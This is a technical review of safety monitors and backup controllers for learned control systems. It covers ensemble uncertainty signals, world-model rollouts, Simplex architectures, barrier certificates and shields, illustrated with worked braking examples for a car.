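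Hoel and colleagues used an ensemble of ten members and measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. During training, one randomly chosen member picked the actions for each episode, an approximate form of posterior sampling. After training, the spread of the same ten members determined when the truck fell back on braking, so one ensemble can be used both to sample actions and to switch to a backup. According to Young, members become true posterior samples if their initial weights come from the prior and the training procedure stays anchored to it. In a deep network the designer has to pick the prior's scale, and Hoel and colleagues chose their settings by an informal search.

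### Separating disagreement from noise

The formula for $u$ compares single predictions. When each member predicts a whole probability distribution, a common measure is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the members:

$$JR = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = \frac{1}{1-r}\log_2\sum_i p_i^{\,r}.$$

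The designer chooses the order $r$. As $r$ approaches 1, $H$ becomes Shannon entropy. Setting $r = 2$ is convenient because the entropy of a Gaussian mixture then has an exact formula.

Suppose four networks each predict the probability that a car will stop in time if it brakes now.

| Predicted probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
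| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The averaged forecast is even odds in both rows. *JUCAL* (2026) uses the same contrast to separate aleatoric uncertainty, where every member spreads its probability across the answers, from epistemic uncertainty, where each member puts all its probability on a different answer. But the car should brake in both cases. A divergence of zero means only that the members give the same odds, so the safety check has to account for aleatoric uncertainty separately.

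The divergence also has a ceiling of $\log_2 M$. For example, if two members predict the car's deceleration as Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², the order-2 divergence is 0.97 bits for means of 6 and 8 m/s² and 1.00 bits for means of 4 and 8 m/s². The scores are almost the same, but at 20 m/s the predicted stopping distances are 33.3 m and 25 m in the first case and 50 m and 25 m in the second. The plain variance is more useful when the size of the possible error matters, as it does for a braking point.

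### Members that agree and are all wrong

If $y$ is the state that actually follows, simple algebra gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert f_m - y\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu - y\rVert^2 + u.$$

The members' average squared error is therefore never smaller than their disagreement, so a high $u$ proves that some of them are wrong. The error of their mean can be any size even when $u$ is low. For example, five networks trained only on dry roads may all predict a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a wet road where the true value is 4 m/s². Their disagreement is then zero, and a car that relies on them starts braking 25 m from the obstacle and hits it at 14.1 m/s.

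Ensemble members often make the same errors because they usually share their data and architecture. *Position* illustrates this with an ensemble fitted to synthetic data that had almost no noise. In a region where all the networks fitted the true function badly, their disagreement stayed low and their noise estimate rose to account for the error. A designer relying on those two numbers would attribute the error to random noise when the model was at fault.

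An ensemble's disagreement can rank prediction errors well but greatly underestimate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published model that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot and uses a five-member ensemble to estimate its uncertainty. The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error over 100 predicted steps, but at a single step it was 8.3 times smaller than the error. Only 16% of single-step errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian, and at 100 steps the figure was 4.6%. A single correction factor cannot fix this, because the factor needed to restore 68% grows from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps.

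Singh attributes part of the gap to how the ensemble is built. The members share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in what the small remaining parts compute. The program also feeds the average prediction back to every member, which stops their differences from building up over time. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the 4.6% to 33%. In Singh's own models, three fully separate networks run this way reached 48%. The data come from one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no controller on the model, so the practical effect of the error is unknown.

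A good ranking would be enough for a trigger if it held in unfamiliar conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error when the actions came from a policy suited to the task. With random actions it was 0.027, almost no relation. The result covers one family of models with five training seeds, but it is worrying because the trigger is meant to catch departures from familiar behaviour.

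### Uncertainty that falls while the error grows

Many recent controllers work from camera images. A recurrent latent model compresses the images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. The model can feed each prediction back in as its next input to produce a rollout, a simulated future that needs no further images. Controllers can learn and plan inside rollouts, so a designer might hope to use the disagreement along a rollout as an early warning.

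Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether that works in *Biased Dreams*. They used two versions of the latent model from Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making three different figures run or hop. Each task had five training runs with different random seeds and a million steps of experience per run. Five additional networks predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the signal. The team collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states for every trained model.

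They then used the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. They ran ten rollouts from each state, replayed the same actions in the simulator and measured the error in the predicted body positions. From familiar starts, the error grew while the disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar starts, the disagreement began high and quickly fell to the familiar level, while the error kept growing. Each curve averages 500 rollouts.

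Berger and colleagues suggest that this happens because latent states well covered by the training data act as attractors, so rollouts drift back towards them whether or not the real plant would. By contrast, when an ensemble worked directly on joint positions and speeds, its predictions became unstable outside the training data and its uncertainty rose with the error. The latent models' rollouts also systematically overestimated reward, so a planner would tend to favour futures that were predicted wrongly. When a new image corrected the latent state at every step, predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate.

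Selection may explain part of the fall in disagreement from unfamiliar starts, since states picked for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The familiar starts are stronger evidence because disagreement stayed flat as the error grew, even though selection would push it upwards. The evidence for the attractor itself is weaker, as it rests on two-dimensional plots of the latent states and Berger and colleagues call it qualitative. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports that predictions in another model family moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but its prespecified test did not establish an attractor.

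A trigger should not depend on disagreement far along a rollout. The evidence is better for disagreement one step ahead of a fresh observation, but only for detecting novelty that shows up in the inputs.

### Measuring the prediction error during operation

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) constructs a case in which an ensemble's uncertainty score fails to detect a novel situation. A simulated car drives through a zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in any of the 1,500 training trajectories. The ensemble's Jensen–Rényi score, which the safety filter UNISafe uses as its trigger, was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the trigger threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

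Their alternative compares each prediction with the outcome. At every step, the program encodes the new image as a latent state $z_t$ and measures its distance $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$ from the predicted state $\hat z_t$. A conformal rule uses recent errors to set a radius, which it widens after an error exceeds it. The program then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value. This value is a learned estimate of how close the plant will come to failure even with the best evasive action. If the lowest value is below a threshold, a safety policy takes over. In the fast zone, the error rose at once and the car steered away in time.

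Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received images ten steps old, the best competing method prevented half as many failed throws as theirs did. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also did well, because the action itself was outside the training data. In a separate simulated task with altered timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the arm before the task was complete.

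The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the robot's settings, the probability is at least 75% that this happens in at most a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of $T$ steps, which is 56% for ten seconds at 15 steps per second. The theorem covers only prediction errors, and Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration trajectories, which may not be true once the safety policy starts making recovery moves that those trajectories lack.

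The method is also reactive, so it works only if an error appears while there is still time to respond. Suppose a car's model was trained on dry roads. In gentle traffic on a wet road, its predictions are still accurate, because gentle braking barely depends on the maximum grip. The first large error comes after the car starts braking at 25 m, when it needed to start at 50 m.

### Planning against the worst plausible prediction

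*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) accounts for uncertainty before an error occurs. Its latent model predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, and the spread reflects things the camera cannot show, such as the amount of oil on a spatula. A second network shifts each prediction towards the worst outcome for safety, and the controller learns to stay safe under those shifts. To keep the shifts plausible, two calibrated limits require the shifted distribution to stay close to the original and the resulting latent states to resemble those in the training data.

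In a simulated car with known disturbances, Seo and Bajcsy could compare the result with the exact answer. Under disturbances to the car's position, the failure rate was 2.1%, compared with 21.8% for an ordinary latent filter. Without the resemblance requirement, the method classed 76% of the safe states as unsafe. Doubling the allowed distance from the original distribution had nearly the same effect, while halving it made the method class 27% of the unsafe states as safe. On a real robot arm that slides fried eggs from a spatula onto a plate, the filter cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

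The search cannot find an outcome that the world model never learned to represent. The limits on the shifts act as penalties during training, so the shifts can exceed them, and the optimisation may miss the worst case. The calibration holds on average over situations like those in the calibration data, and a search for bad outcomes leads away from those situations.

In the braking example, a model trained on wet and dry roads could predict the 4 m/s² case, so the car could start braking at 50 m. If the model was trained only on dry roads, it could not predict that case, and measuring its errors would reveal the problem too late. The lower limit on deceleration then has to come from outside the learned model, for example from measurements of tyres on wet surfaces.

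### Tests to run before relying on the signal

The most informative test leaves a whole condition out of the training data. For the car, the designer trains the model without any wet roads and then checks the signal on wet roads. Randomly splitting the same drives is less informative because it puts nearly identical moments in both the training and test sets. The sample size is the number of independent drives, however many time steps each one contains. Singh points out that with four independent trajectories, the comparison test used in that study cannot produce a p-value below 1/8, even if all four agree.

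The main number to check on the held-out drives is the share of dangerous errors that the signal misses. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a low miss rate matters more for safety than a high score averaged over all thresholds. The designer could, for instance, take every approach in which the model overestimates the deceleration by at least 1 m/s² and count how often the signal stayed below the proposed threshold. The same drives can be used to check whether the ensemble is worth its extra computation. Singh compared disagreement with the number of steps predicted ahead, which takes no computation to obtain, and a designer can do the same with speed or any other quantity that is already available.

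A separate test changes the plant without changing what the sensors show, for example by weakening the simulated brakes by a third or delaying the images by half a second. If the uncertainty signal does not change, the trigger also needs a measure of prediction error. The opposite test changes something irrelevant. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but a neural network's uncertainty is often high there, which triggers the backup unnecessarily.

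The tests should run with the performance controller in the loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that training a policy on a model searches for actions with high predicted reward, and so finds those whose reward the model overestimates. A signal that works on recorded human driving may fail on the actions such a policy selects.

Retraining the ensemble from a different scale of initial weights is an easy check on Young's result. If the signal doubles while the data stay the same, its size carries no information about the plant. Reading the training code is also worthwhile. In the model Singh examined, the noise estimate was 1,827 times smaller than the error, because the expected loss was $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is lowest when the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ is zero.

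Finally, the signal has to arrive in time to switch to the backup, and Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers consider worst-case computing times. Cao and Bansal's method took 39.6 ms per step on average, within the 66.7 ms available at 15 steps per second. Individual steps could still take longer than that, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 1.3 m during each missed step.

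## Building the backup controller and proving where it can take over

A warning is useful only if the backup controller can handle the state in which it takes over. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that achieve 4 m/s² cannot stop in time if it detects a wet road only 30 m from an obstacle, even though the warning is correct. Before choosing a trigger, the designer therefore has to build the backup controller and prove from which states it keeps the plant safe.

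### The parts of a Simplex architecture

According to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used the Simplex architecture to upgrade control software safely while a plant was running. Simplex puts a monitor and a switch between the two controllers and the plant. At every step, the monitor checks the performance controller's proposed command and the present state against the recoverable region, and the switch sends the plant either that command or the backup's. The proof covers only the backup, the monitor and the switch, so an engineer can retrain or replace the performance controller without repeating the proof.

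Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that flies on F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot is the performance controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. The monitor continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when the path, plus a buffer, would meet the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

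### The one-step rule and its proof

Let $C$ be the set of acceptable states, $R$ the recoverable region and $b(x)$ the backup's action in state $x$. The designer has to prove two facts in advance: $R$ lies inside $C$, and the backup never leaves $R$, so that $f(x, b(x), w) \in R$ for every $x \in R$ and every disturbance $w$ that the assumptions allow. The monitor then applies one rule:

$$\text{apply } u \text{ if } f(x,u,w) \in R \text{ for every allowed } w; \quad \text{otherwise apply } b(x).$$

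Safety follows by induction. Suppose the plant starts in $R$ and is still in $R$ at step $k$. If the monitor allows the proposed action, it has checked that every possible next state is in $R$. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup acts, and the next state is in $R$ by the second fact. The plant is therefore in $R$, and so in $C$, at every step. The argument doesn't depend on how the performance controller chose $u$, so it holds even if the network is badly trained or an attacker controls it.

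In the braking example, $R$ contains the states with $v^2/2b_{\min} \le d$, where $b_{\min} = 4$ m/s². Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 s and the car is 53 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. If the car holds this speed until the next check, it will have 51 m left and need 50 m to stop, so the rule allows the command. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² instead, it will have 51.0 m left but need 51.5 m to stop, so the rule blocks the command and the car brakes. A switch based on distance alone could not distinguish these two commands.

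The monitor can also test against a smaller set inside $R$. An allowed action then leads into the smaller set, and the backup still keeps the plant in $R$, so the proof still holds. The only drawback is that the monitor switches earlier. The rule requires knowing every possible next state. Greater uncertainty about the plant adds possible next states, which is one way uncertainty can affect the switching decision.

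### Finding the recoverable region

The braking car has a formula for $R$, but most plants do not. A common method is to look for an invariant set, one that the plant never leaves while the backup is in control. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a damped spring whose position $x_1$ and speed $x_2$ both have to stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

$$V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2.$$

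Under the backup controller, $V$ changes at the rate $-0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is never positive, so a plant that starts with $V \le 1$ keeps $V \le 1$. The states with $V \le 1$ all meet both limits, and they form an ellipse that covers 69% of the acceptable square. Some states in the rest of the square may also be recoverable, but $V$ cannot be used to prove it.

Reachability analysis starts from a region of initial states and computes sets of states that the plant could reach under the backup, rounding each set outwards so that it leaves out no reachable state. Once the new sets fall inside those already computed, the result covers all future time, and the region is proved safe if none of the sets contains an unsafe state. But the rounding errors accumulate. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that the new sets may then never fall inside the earlier ones, or the analysis may certify a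 region much smaller than the region that is actually safe, so that the backup takes over more often than necessary.

They remedy this by continuing the proof during operation. When the performance controller proposes a command that would leave the known region, the backup takes over as usual. A program then tries to prove the backup safe from the state that the command would have led to. If it succeeds, it adds that state and all those reachable from it to the region, and the monitor will allow the command next time. If it fails, it looks for a patch, a short sequence of commands that steers the plant back into the known region. The plant stays safe throughout because the region grows only after a proof succeeds. The method covers plants with linear equations of motion that may change between several modes.

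### Barrier certificates and the microgrid study

A barrier certificate is a function $h$ that is negative at every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the backup acts. For the car, $h = 2b_{\min}d - v^2$ works. If full braking achieves a deceleration $b \ge b_{\min}$, then $h$ changes at the rate $2v(b - b_{\min})$, which is never negative, so if $h \ge 0$ when the car starts braking, it stays that way. The general condition is $\dot h \ge -\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with $\sigma(0) = 0$. This allows $h$ to fall, but the limit on how fast it can fall shrinks to zero as $h$ approaches zero.

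Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule from $h$ automatically. Computing all reachable next states at every step is expensive, so they predict $h$ one control period $\eta$ ahead with a Taylor polynomial:

$$\hat h(x,u) = h(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h^{(i)}(x,u)}{i!}\,\eta^i,$$

where $h^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th time derivative of $h$ under the proposed action. They also compute in advance a bound $\lambda(u)$ on the error of this prediction, valid while the state stays within a stated operating range. The backup takes over if $\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$, or if the state is so near the edge of the range that it could leave during the next period. At run time this amounts to evaluating a polynomial.

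The published proof has a small gap. It uses $\hat h - \lambda$ as a lower bound on $h$ throughout the period, but $\hat h$ is the predicted value at the end, and $h$ could fall below zero and recover before then. Using the polynomial's minimum over the period instead closes the gap with little extra computation.

The test plant was a simulated microgrid, a local electricity network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The output voltage of the solar panels' inverter had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a droop controller, a simple, traditional voltage regulator, and the performance controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The certificates for three configurations of the grid were polynomials with 41, 67 and 92 terms.

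In the first configuration, the network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 ms on average, compared with 102.3 ms for the backup, and the switch never triggered during these comparisons. To test how early the switch acts, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The backup took over after 127.4 periods on average, about 9 ms before the voltage would have crossed the limit at 130.2 periods. They also searched 100,000 starting states per configuration for small input disturbances that would make the network fail, and found 8, 6 and 5 such disturbances in the three configurations. The switch prevented the violations that all of these disturbances caused when the network ran alone.

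The rule was thus neither late nor overcautious, but the certificate applies to equations that omit the transmission lines and all noise. The voltages from these equations differed from the more detailed simulator's by up to 0.21%, and the proof doesn't account for this difference. Damare and colleagues leave noise and uncertain dynamics to future work. A designer could account for them by requiring $h$ to stay above a positive margin, provided the model error has a known bound.

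### Checking a stored plan instead of verifying the backup

Some good backups are too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop that requirement and have a decision module check one concrete plan at a time. A plan is permanently safe if it keeps every state acceptable under every allowed disturbance, with its last command repeated forever. The module always holds one such plan, and each step runs as follows:

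1. The performance controller proposes a command.
2. The unverified backup builds a plan that begins with this command.
3. The module simulates the new plan and stores it in place of the old one if it is permanently safe. Otherwise the old plan stays.
4. The plant receives the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from the plan.

The induction is now over plans. The first stored plan is assumed to be permanently safe, and only another permanently safe plan can replace it. After the first command of a safe plan is carried out, the rest of the plan is safe from the next state. If the backup produces unusable output or the check takes too long, the plant continues with the stored plan.

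Mehmood and colleagues simulated robots that started on a circle and each had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. They cut short the optimisation in both controllers so that the controllers sometimes produced unsafe plans. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots arrived without any two coming closer than 1.724 units.

Safety now depends on the checker rather than the backup, and this checker has a flaw. It accepts a plan if the robots stay far enough apart during the plan and their straight paths afterwards do not cross. But two robots approaching each other along parallel lines 1 unit apart will pass closer than the required 1.7, even though their paths never cross. The checker should instead compute the smallest future distance between each pair.

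The second study used F-16 simulations, with a backup made of neural networks that approximate a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system was designed mainly for pairs of aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues applied it to larger groups. The final check is sounder because it requires the aircraft to be nearly level and all the distances between them to be growing, and in straight, steady flight a growing distance never shrinks again.

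| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation with the checker (limit 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

A second benefit appeared with four aircraft, where the networks alone were safe but forced wide detours, while the checker overrode the direct routes only as much as the limit required.

These F-16 guarantees hold for a single predicted future without disturbances. For seven robots with linear equations of motion, the team could also compute, in about 2 ms, all possible futures under small disturbances, but they call this calculation intractable for large nonlinear systems. Simulation speed limits how far ahead they can check. Their simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, but with 15 aircraft on one processor, it could look only about 7 seconds ahead in the two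 seconds between decisions.

### Shields for discrete actions

With a finite list of actions, such as a robot's moves on a grid, a shield can apply the one-step rule by looking up the states each action could lead to. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes this for a model in which $F(s,a)$ is the set of all states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$, however unlikely. A safety controller $C_t$ assigns each state a set of permitted actions at time $t$, and its domain is the set of states where it permits at least one. Every state in the domain must be acceptable, and every permitted action must lead into the domain of $C_{t+1}$, so that domain takes the place of $R$. The shield passes action $a$ if $F(s,a)$ lies entirely in the domain of $C_{t+1}$, and otherwise substitutes an action that $C_t$ permits.

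A policy is *verified safe relative to a safety controller* at a state if every action it might take there passes this test. The result depends on the safety controller as well as the action. Suppose a warehouse robot is about to drive onto a ramp. If its safety controller can only stop on level floor, the ramp lies outside the domain and the shield blocks the move. If the safety controller can also descend the ramp, the same move is verified safe. A rejected action may therefore be harmless, and a better backup lets the performance controller take more actions.

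A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe region or stuck there. Jin and colleagues use a shield that checks several steps ahead. If the current policy would fail the test within those steps, a program simulates the robot with the shield active and uses the results to choose among the safe actions. Errors in this simulation can reduce reward but not safety, because the chosen action still has to pass the one-step test.

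### Backups that are unsafe in some states

Braking, landing and handing over to a human are each unsafe in some states. Full braking on a motorway, for example, can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² while another follows at the same speed. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap has to be at least 38.3 m to avoid a collision. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the required gap falls to 13.5 m, but that car needs 50 m of clear road ahead rather than 25 m. The recoverable region for the motorway therefore has to account for the gap behind, and the better backup depends on the traffic. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is still not safe, because more traffic will arrive. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a plan that ends with the car stopped at the side of the road.

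For drones, one suggested backup is to fly to the nearest emergency landing site. The recoverable region depends on the battery and the wind. A drone with enough charge to fly for one minute at an airspeed of 10 m/s must be within 600 m of the site in still air, or 360 m against a headwind of 4 m/s. A drone above a busy road and out of range of any site has no safe landing, so the monitor has to switch to the backup before the drone gets there.

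A human is the weakest of these backups, because nobody can prove how soon an inattentive person will respond. If a driver needs 8 s to take over, a car at 20 m/s travels 160 m before then. The F-16 student was unconscious and could not respond when an automatic voice called out the altitude and then ordered a pull-up, or when the instructor radioed three times. A handover needs another backup to keep the plant safe until the human takes over.

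In some states, Auto GCAS's own manoeuvre would do harm. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that prevent the system from activating during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots have to land and refuel, so the designers could not keep the aircraft out of these states. The aircraft has no automatic protection in them, and a certificate for the system has to exclude them.

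Several backups can cover more states than a single backup can. If each has a proved region, the monitor can allow any action whose possible next states all lie in at least one of the regions. A suitable backup is then always available when the monitor switches, and the same induction applies. A related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, and a popular rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre is left and then use it.

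In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) propose an ordered list of fallbacks for when no candidate action passes the shield. The robot first makes a safe stop. If that fails, it reverses to the last state that had an admissible action, then searches again with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and finally asks a human to operate it remotely. The list's safety depends almost entirely on the stop. Zhong and colleagues assume engineers have verified it for every state in the operating range, and their shield allows an action only if the robot can still stop afterwards, which is the one-step rule again. While this assumption holds, the other three options help the robot resume its task.

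If the assumption fails, perhaps because the robot carries an unmodelled load, reversing and searching again rely on the same faulty model, and the human, who is the last option, may answer too late. Zhong and colleagues make no claim about hazards outside the shield's model. In their simulations, a robot that chose at random among actions approved by the shield still collided in 7% of episodes.

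When no backup applies, no action is proven safe, and the certificate has already failed. The designer should still specify what the plant does in this case. The car 30 m from the obstacle on a wet road cannot avoid a collision, but full braking reduces its speed at impact from 20 to 12.6 m/s.

### A backup that also reaches a goal

A car that never leaves its parking space meets most safety certificates, because they don't require it to reach a goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) starts from a backup that, from any state, eventually brings the plant to a set of goal states and keeps it there. The paper's method, CALF-Wrapper, combines this backup with a learned policy and preserves that property.

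The wrapper uses the learned policy's critic, a network trained to estimate future reward. It stores a reference value, initially the critic's estimate for the first state. Whenever the current estimate exceeds the reference by at least a fixed amount $\nu$, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise the learned policy acts with probability $\rho_t$, and the backup acts with probability $1-\rho_t$. The values of $\rho_t$ can start as high as 1 but must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. By default the backup also acts whenever the plant is in the goal set.

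The proof shows that the learned policy acts only finitely many times. If the critic starts at $v_0$ and never exceeds $\bar v$, the reference can rise at most $(\bar v - v_0)/\nu$ times. Because the $\rho_t$ have a finite sum, random choices also favour the learned policy only finitely many times, with probability one. After some step the backup therefore acts alone, and it reaches the goal from wherever the learned policy left the plant.

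This requires a backup that succeeds from every state the learned policy could reach, which excludes plants that can crash irrecoverably. The backup must succeed with probability one, even though the theorem appears to allow it to fail with some probability $\varepsilon$. This follows from a standard zero-one law, because the requirement covers every state, including those reached late in a bad run.

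Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated tasks, with learned policies from early, middle and late stages of training. With a cautious setting, the wrapper reached the goal in all 100 trials of every combination of task and policy. On the pendulum-balancing task with the best policy, it scored −203 on average, compared with −373 for the backup alone and −341 for the learned policy alone, which reached the goal in only 77% of trials. Looser settings sometimes left the backup too little time to reach the goal. With a poor pendulum policy, the loosest setting reached it in 2% of trials. This result is compatible with the theorem, which covers only what happens eventually.

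A controller can also reach the goal by a poor route. In one task, an underwater vehicle had to reach an opening while avoiding a contaminated zone. With a poor learned policy, the vehicle always arrived under the cautious setting but scored −1,889, far worse than the backup's −660. Malaniya and colleagues state that their results do not establish constraint satisfaction or collision avoidance, and they leave a method with both guarantees to future work.

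The one-step rule can achieve both in theory. Suppose the backup keeps the plant in $R$ and reaches the goal from every state in $R$. If the monitor also substitutes the backup's action whenever a learned action could take the plant out of $R$, the plant stays in $R$ by the induction above. These substitutions only reduce the number of learned actions, so the backup still eventually acts alone, starting from a state in $R$, and reaches the goal.

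## Deciding when uncertainty should trigger the backup

The one-step rule allows an action if every possible next state lies in the recoverable region. A learned controller usually models the plant only with a posterior or an ensemble, so its designer has to decide how the switching rule accounts for that uncertainty, and there are two common ways to do this.

Under rule A, the monitor keeps a confidence set, which is a set of models that contains the true one with a stated probability. The backup takes over if any model in the set predicts that the proposed action could take the plant out of the recoverable region. Under rule B, the monitor computes an uncertainty score, such as the disagreement of an ensemble, and the backup takes over when the score passes a threshold. Rule A has a safety proof, but rule B is much easier to run on a large neural network, and most recent experiments use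 it.

### The proof for rule A

Each model $f$ has its own recoverable region $R_f$, a set of acceptable states that the backup never leaves if $f$ is the true plant. Let $M_t$ be the confidence set at step $t$ and $b(x)$ the backup's action in state $x$. Rule A is then

$$\text{apply } u \text{ if } f(x,u,w) \in R_f \text{ for every } f \in M_t \text{ and every allowed } w; \quad \text{otherwise apply } b(x).$$

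The main assumption is that the set contains the true plant $f^*$ at all times with high probability:

$$P(f^* \in M_t \text{ for all } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The plant also has to start in a state that is recoverable under every model in the initial set.

Suppose the set contains the true model $f^*$ at all times. The plant then starts in $R_{f^*}$, and the monitor checks every action against $f^*$ before allowing it. The induction for the one-step rule therefore applies, and the plant stays in $R_{f^*}$, where every state is acceptable. The probability that the set fails to contain $f^*$ at some time is at most $\delta$, so Rule A is safe over the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$.

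The monitor does not need to identify the true model. A larger confidence set makes the backup take over more often, but extra switches don't invalidate the safety proof, because the backup is safe at every step. A designer can therefore add any other trigger alongside rule A, including rule B.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) applies a similar idea to noise. Its filter guards against every probability distribution in a set around the estimated one, and assumes that the true distribution is in that set. It also assumes there is a backup policy that keeps the plant in a known set of states with a stated probability.

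### Rule A in the braking example

The car again travels at 20 m/s, and full braking slows it at 4, 6 or 8 m/s² with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The smallest deceleration in the confidence set gives the longest stopping distance, so it determines when the car brakes. If the set contains all three values, the car brakes at 50 m and never hits the obstacle.

Dropping the least likely value, 4 m/s², leaves a set with posterior probability 0.9. The car now brakes at 33.3 m and collides with probability 0.1, exactly the $\delta$ that the proof allows. These collisions all happen at 11.5 m/s, on the slippery roads the designer left out. A designer who wants $\delta = 0.05$ has to keep all three values.

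*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a different rule, in which a safety policy takes over only when all ensemble members predict that the next state is unsafe. This avoids many needless switches, and each member is statistically calibrated on its own. With the three uncalibrated braking models, however, the car would not switch to its backup until even the most optimistic model predicted danger.

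| Full braking starts when a later start would fail under | Distance left | Collision probability | Impact speed if the true value is 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of 4, 6 and 8 m/s² | 50 m | 0 | 10 m/s |
| either of 6 and 8 m/s² | 33.3 m | 0.1 | 14.1 m/s |
| all of 4, 6 and 8 m/s² | 25 m | 0.4 | 15.8 m/s |

The last column shows what happens when the main assumption is false. At 3 m/s² the car needs 66.7 m to stop, so it crashes under every version of the rule. More data would only shift the posterior towards 4 m/s², the nearest value in the set, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Adding 3 m/s² to the set prevents the crash, but then the car brakes at 66.7 m on every road and, at 8 m/s², stops 41.7 m short of the obstacle.

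### Why a score threshold proves nothing by itself

Rule B doesn't link the uncertainty score to the plant's next state. The dry-road ensemble described earlier has zero disagreement on a wet road, so no positive threshold would trigger the backup. An action is a hazard if it would take the plant out of the recoverable region, and a miss is a hazard whose score stays below the threshold. Rule B has no guarantee without a limit on how often misses happen.

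Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that such a limit bounds the probability of leaving the recoverable region in one step. They assume that the plant is deterministic and starts in the region, that the backup keeps it there, and that a new hazard scores below the threshold with probability at most $\delta$. The plant stays in the region whenever an action is rejected, so it can leave only if a hazard scores below the threshold. The probability of leaving in one step is therefore at most $\delta$.

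This guarantee is weaker than rule A's, whose $\delta$ covers the whole run. Per-step bounds add up, so with $\delta = 0.02$ the total bound reaches 1 after 50 steps and no longer guarantees anything.

### One ensemble for sampling and switching

The truck controller described earlier used the same ensemble to sample actions in training and to trigger braking afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) applied this method to a simulated car crossing an intersection. Ten networks with randomized priors estimated the future reward of taking the right of way, giving way, or following one of up to four other cars.

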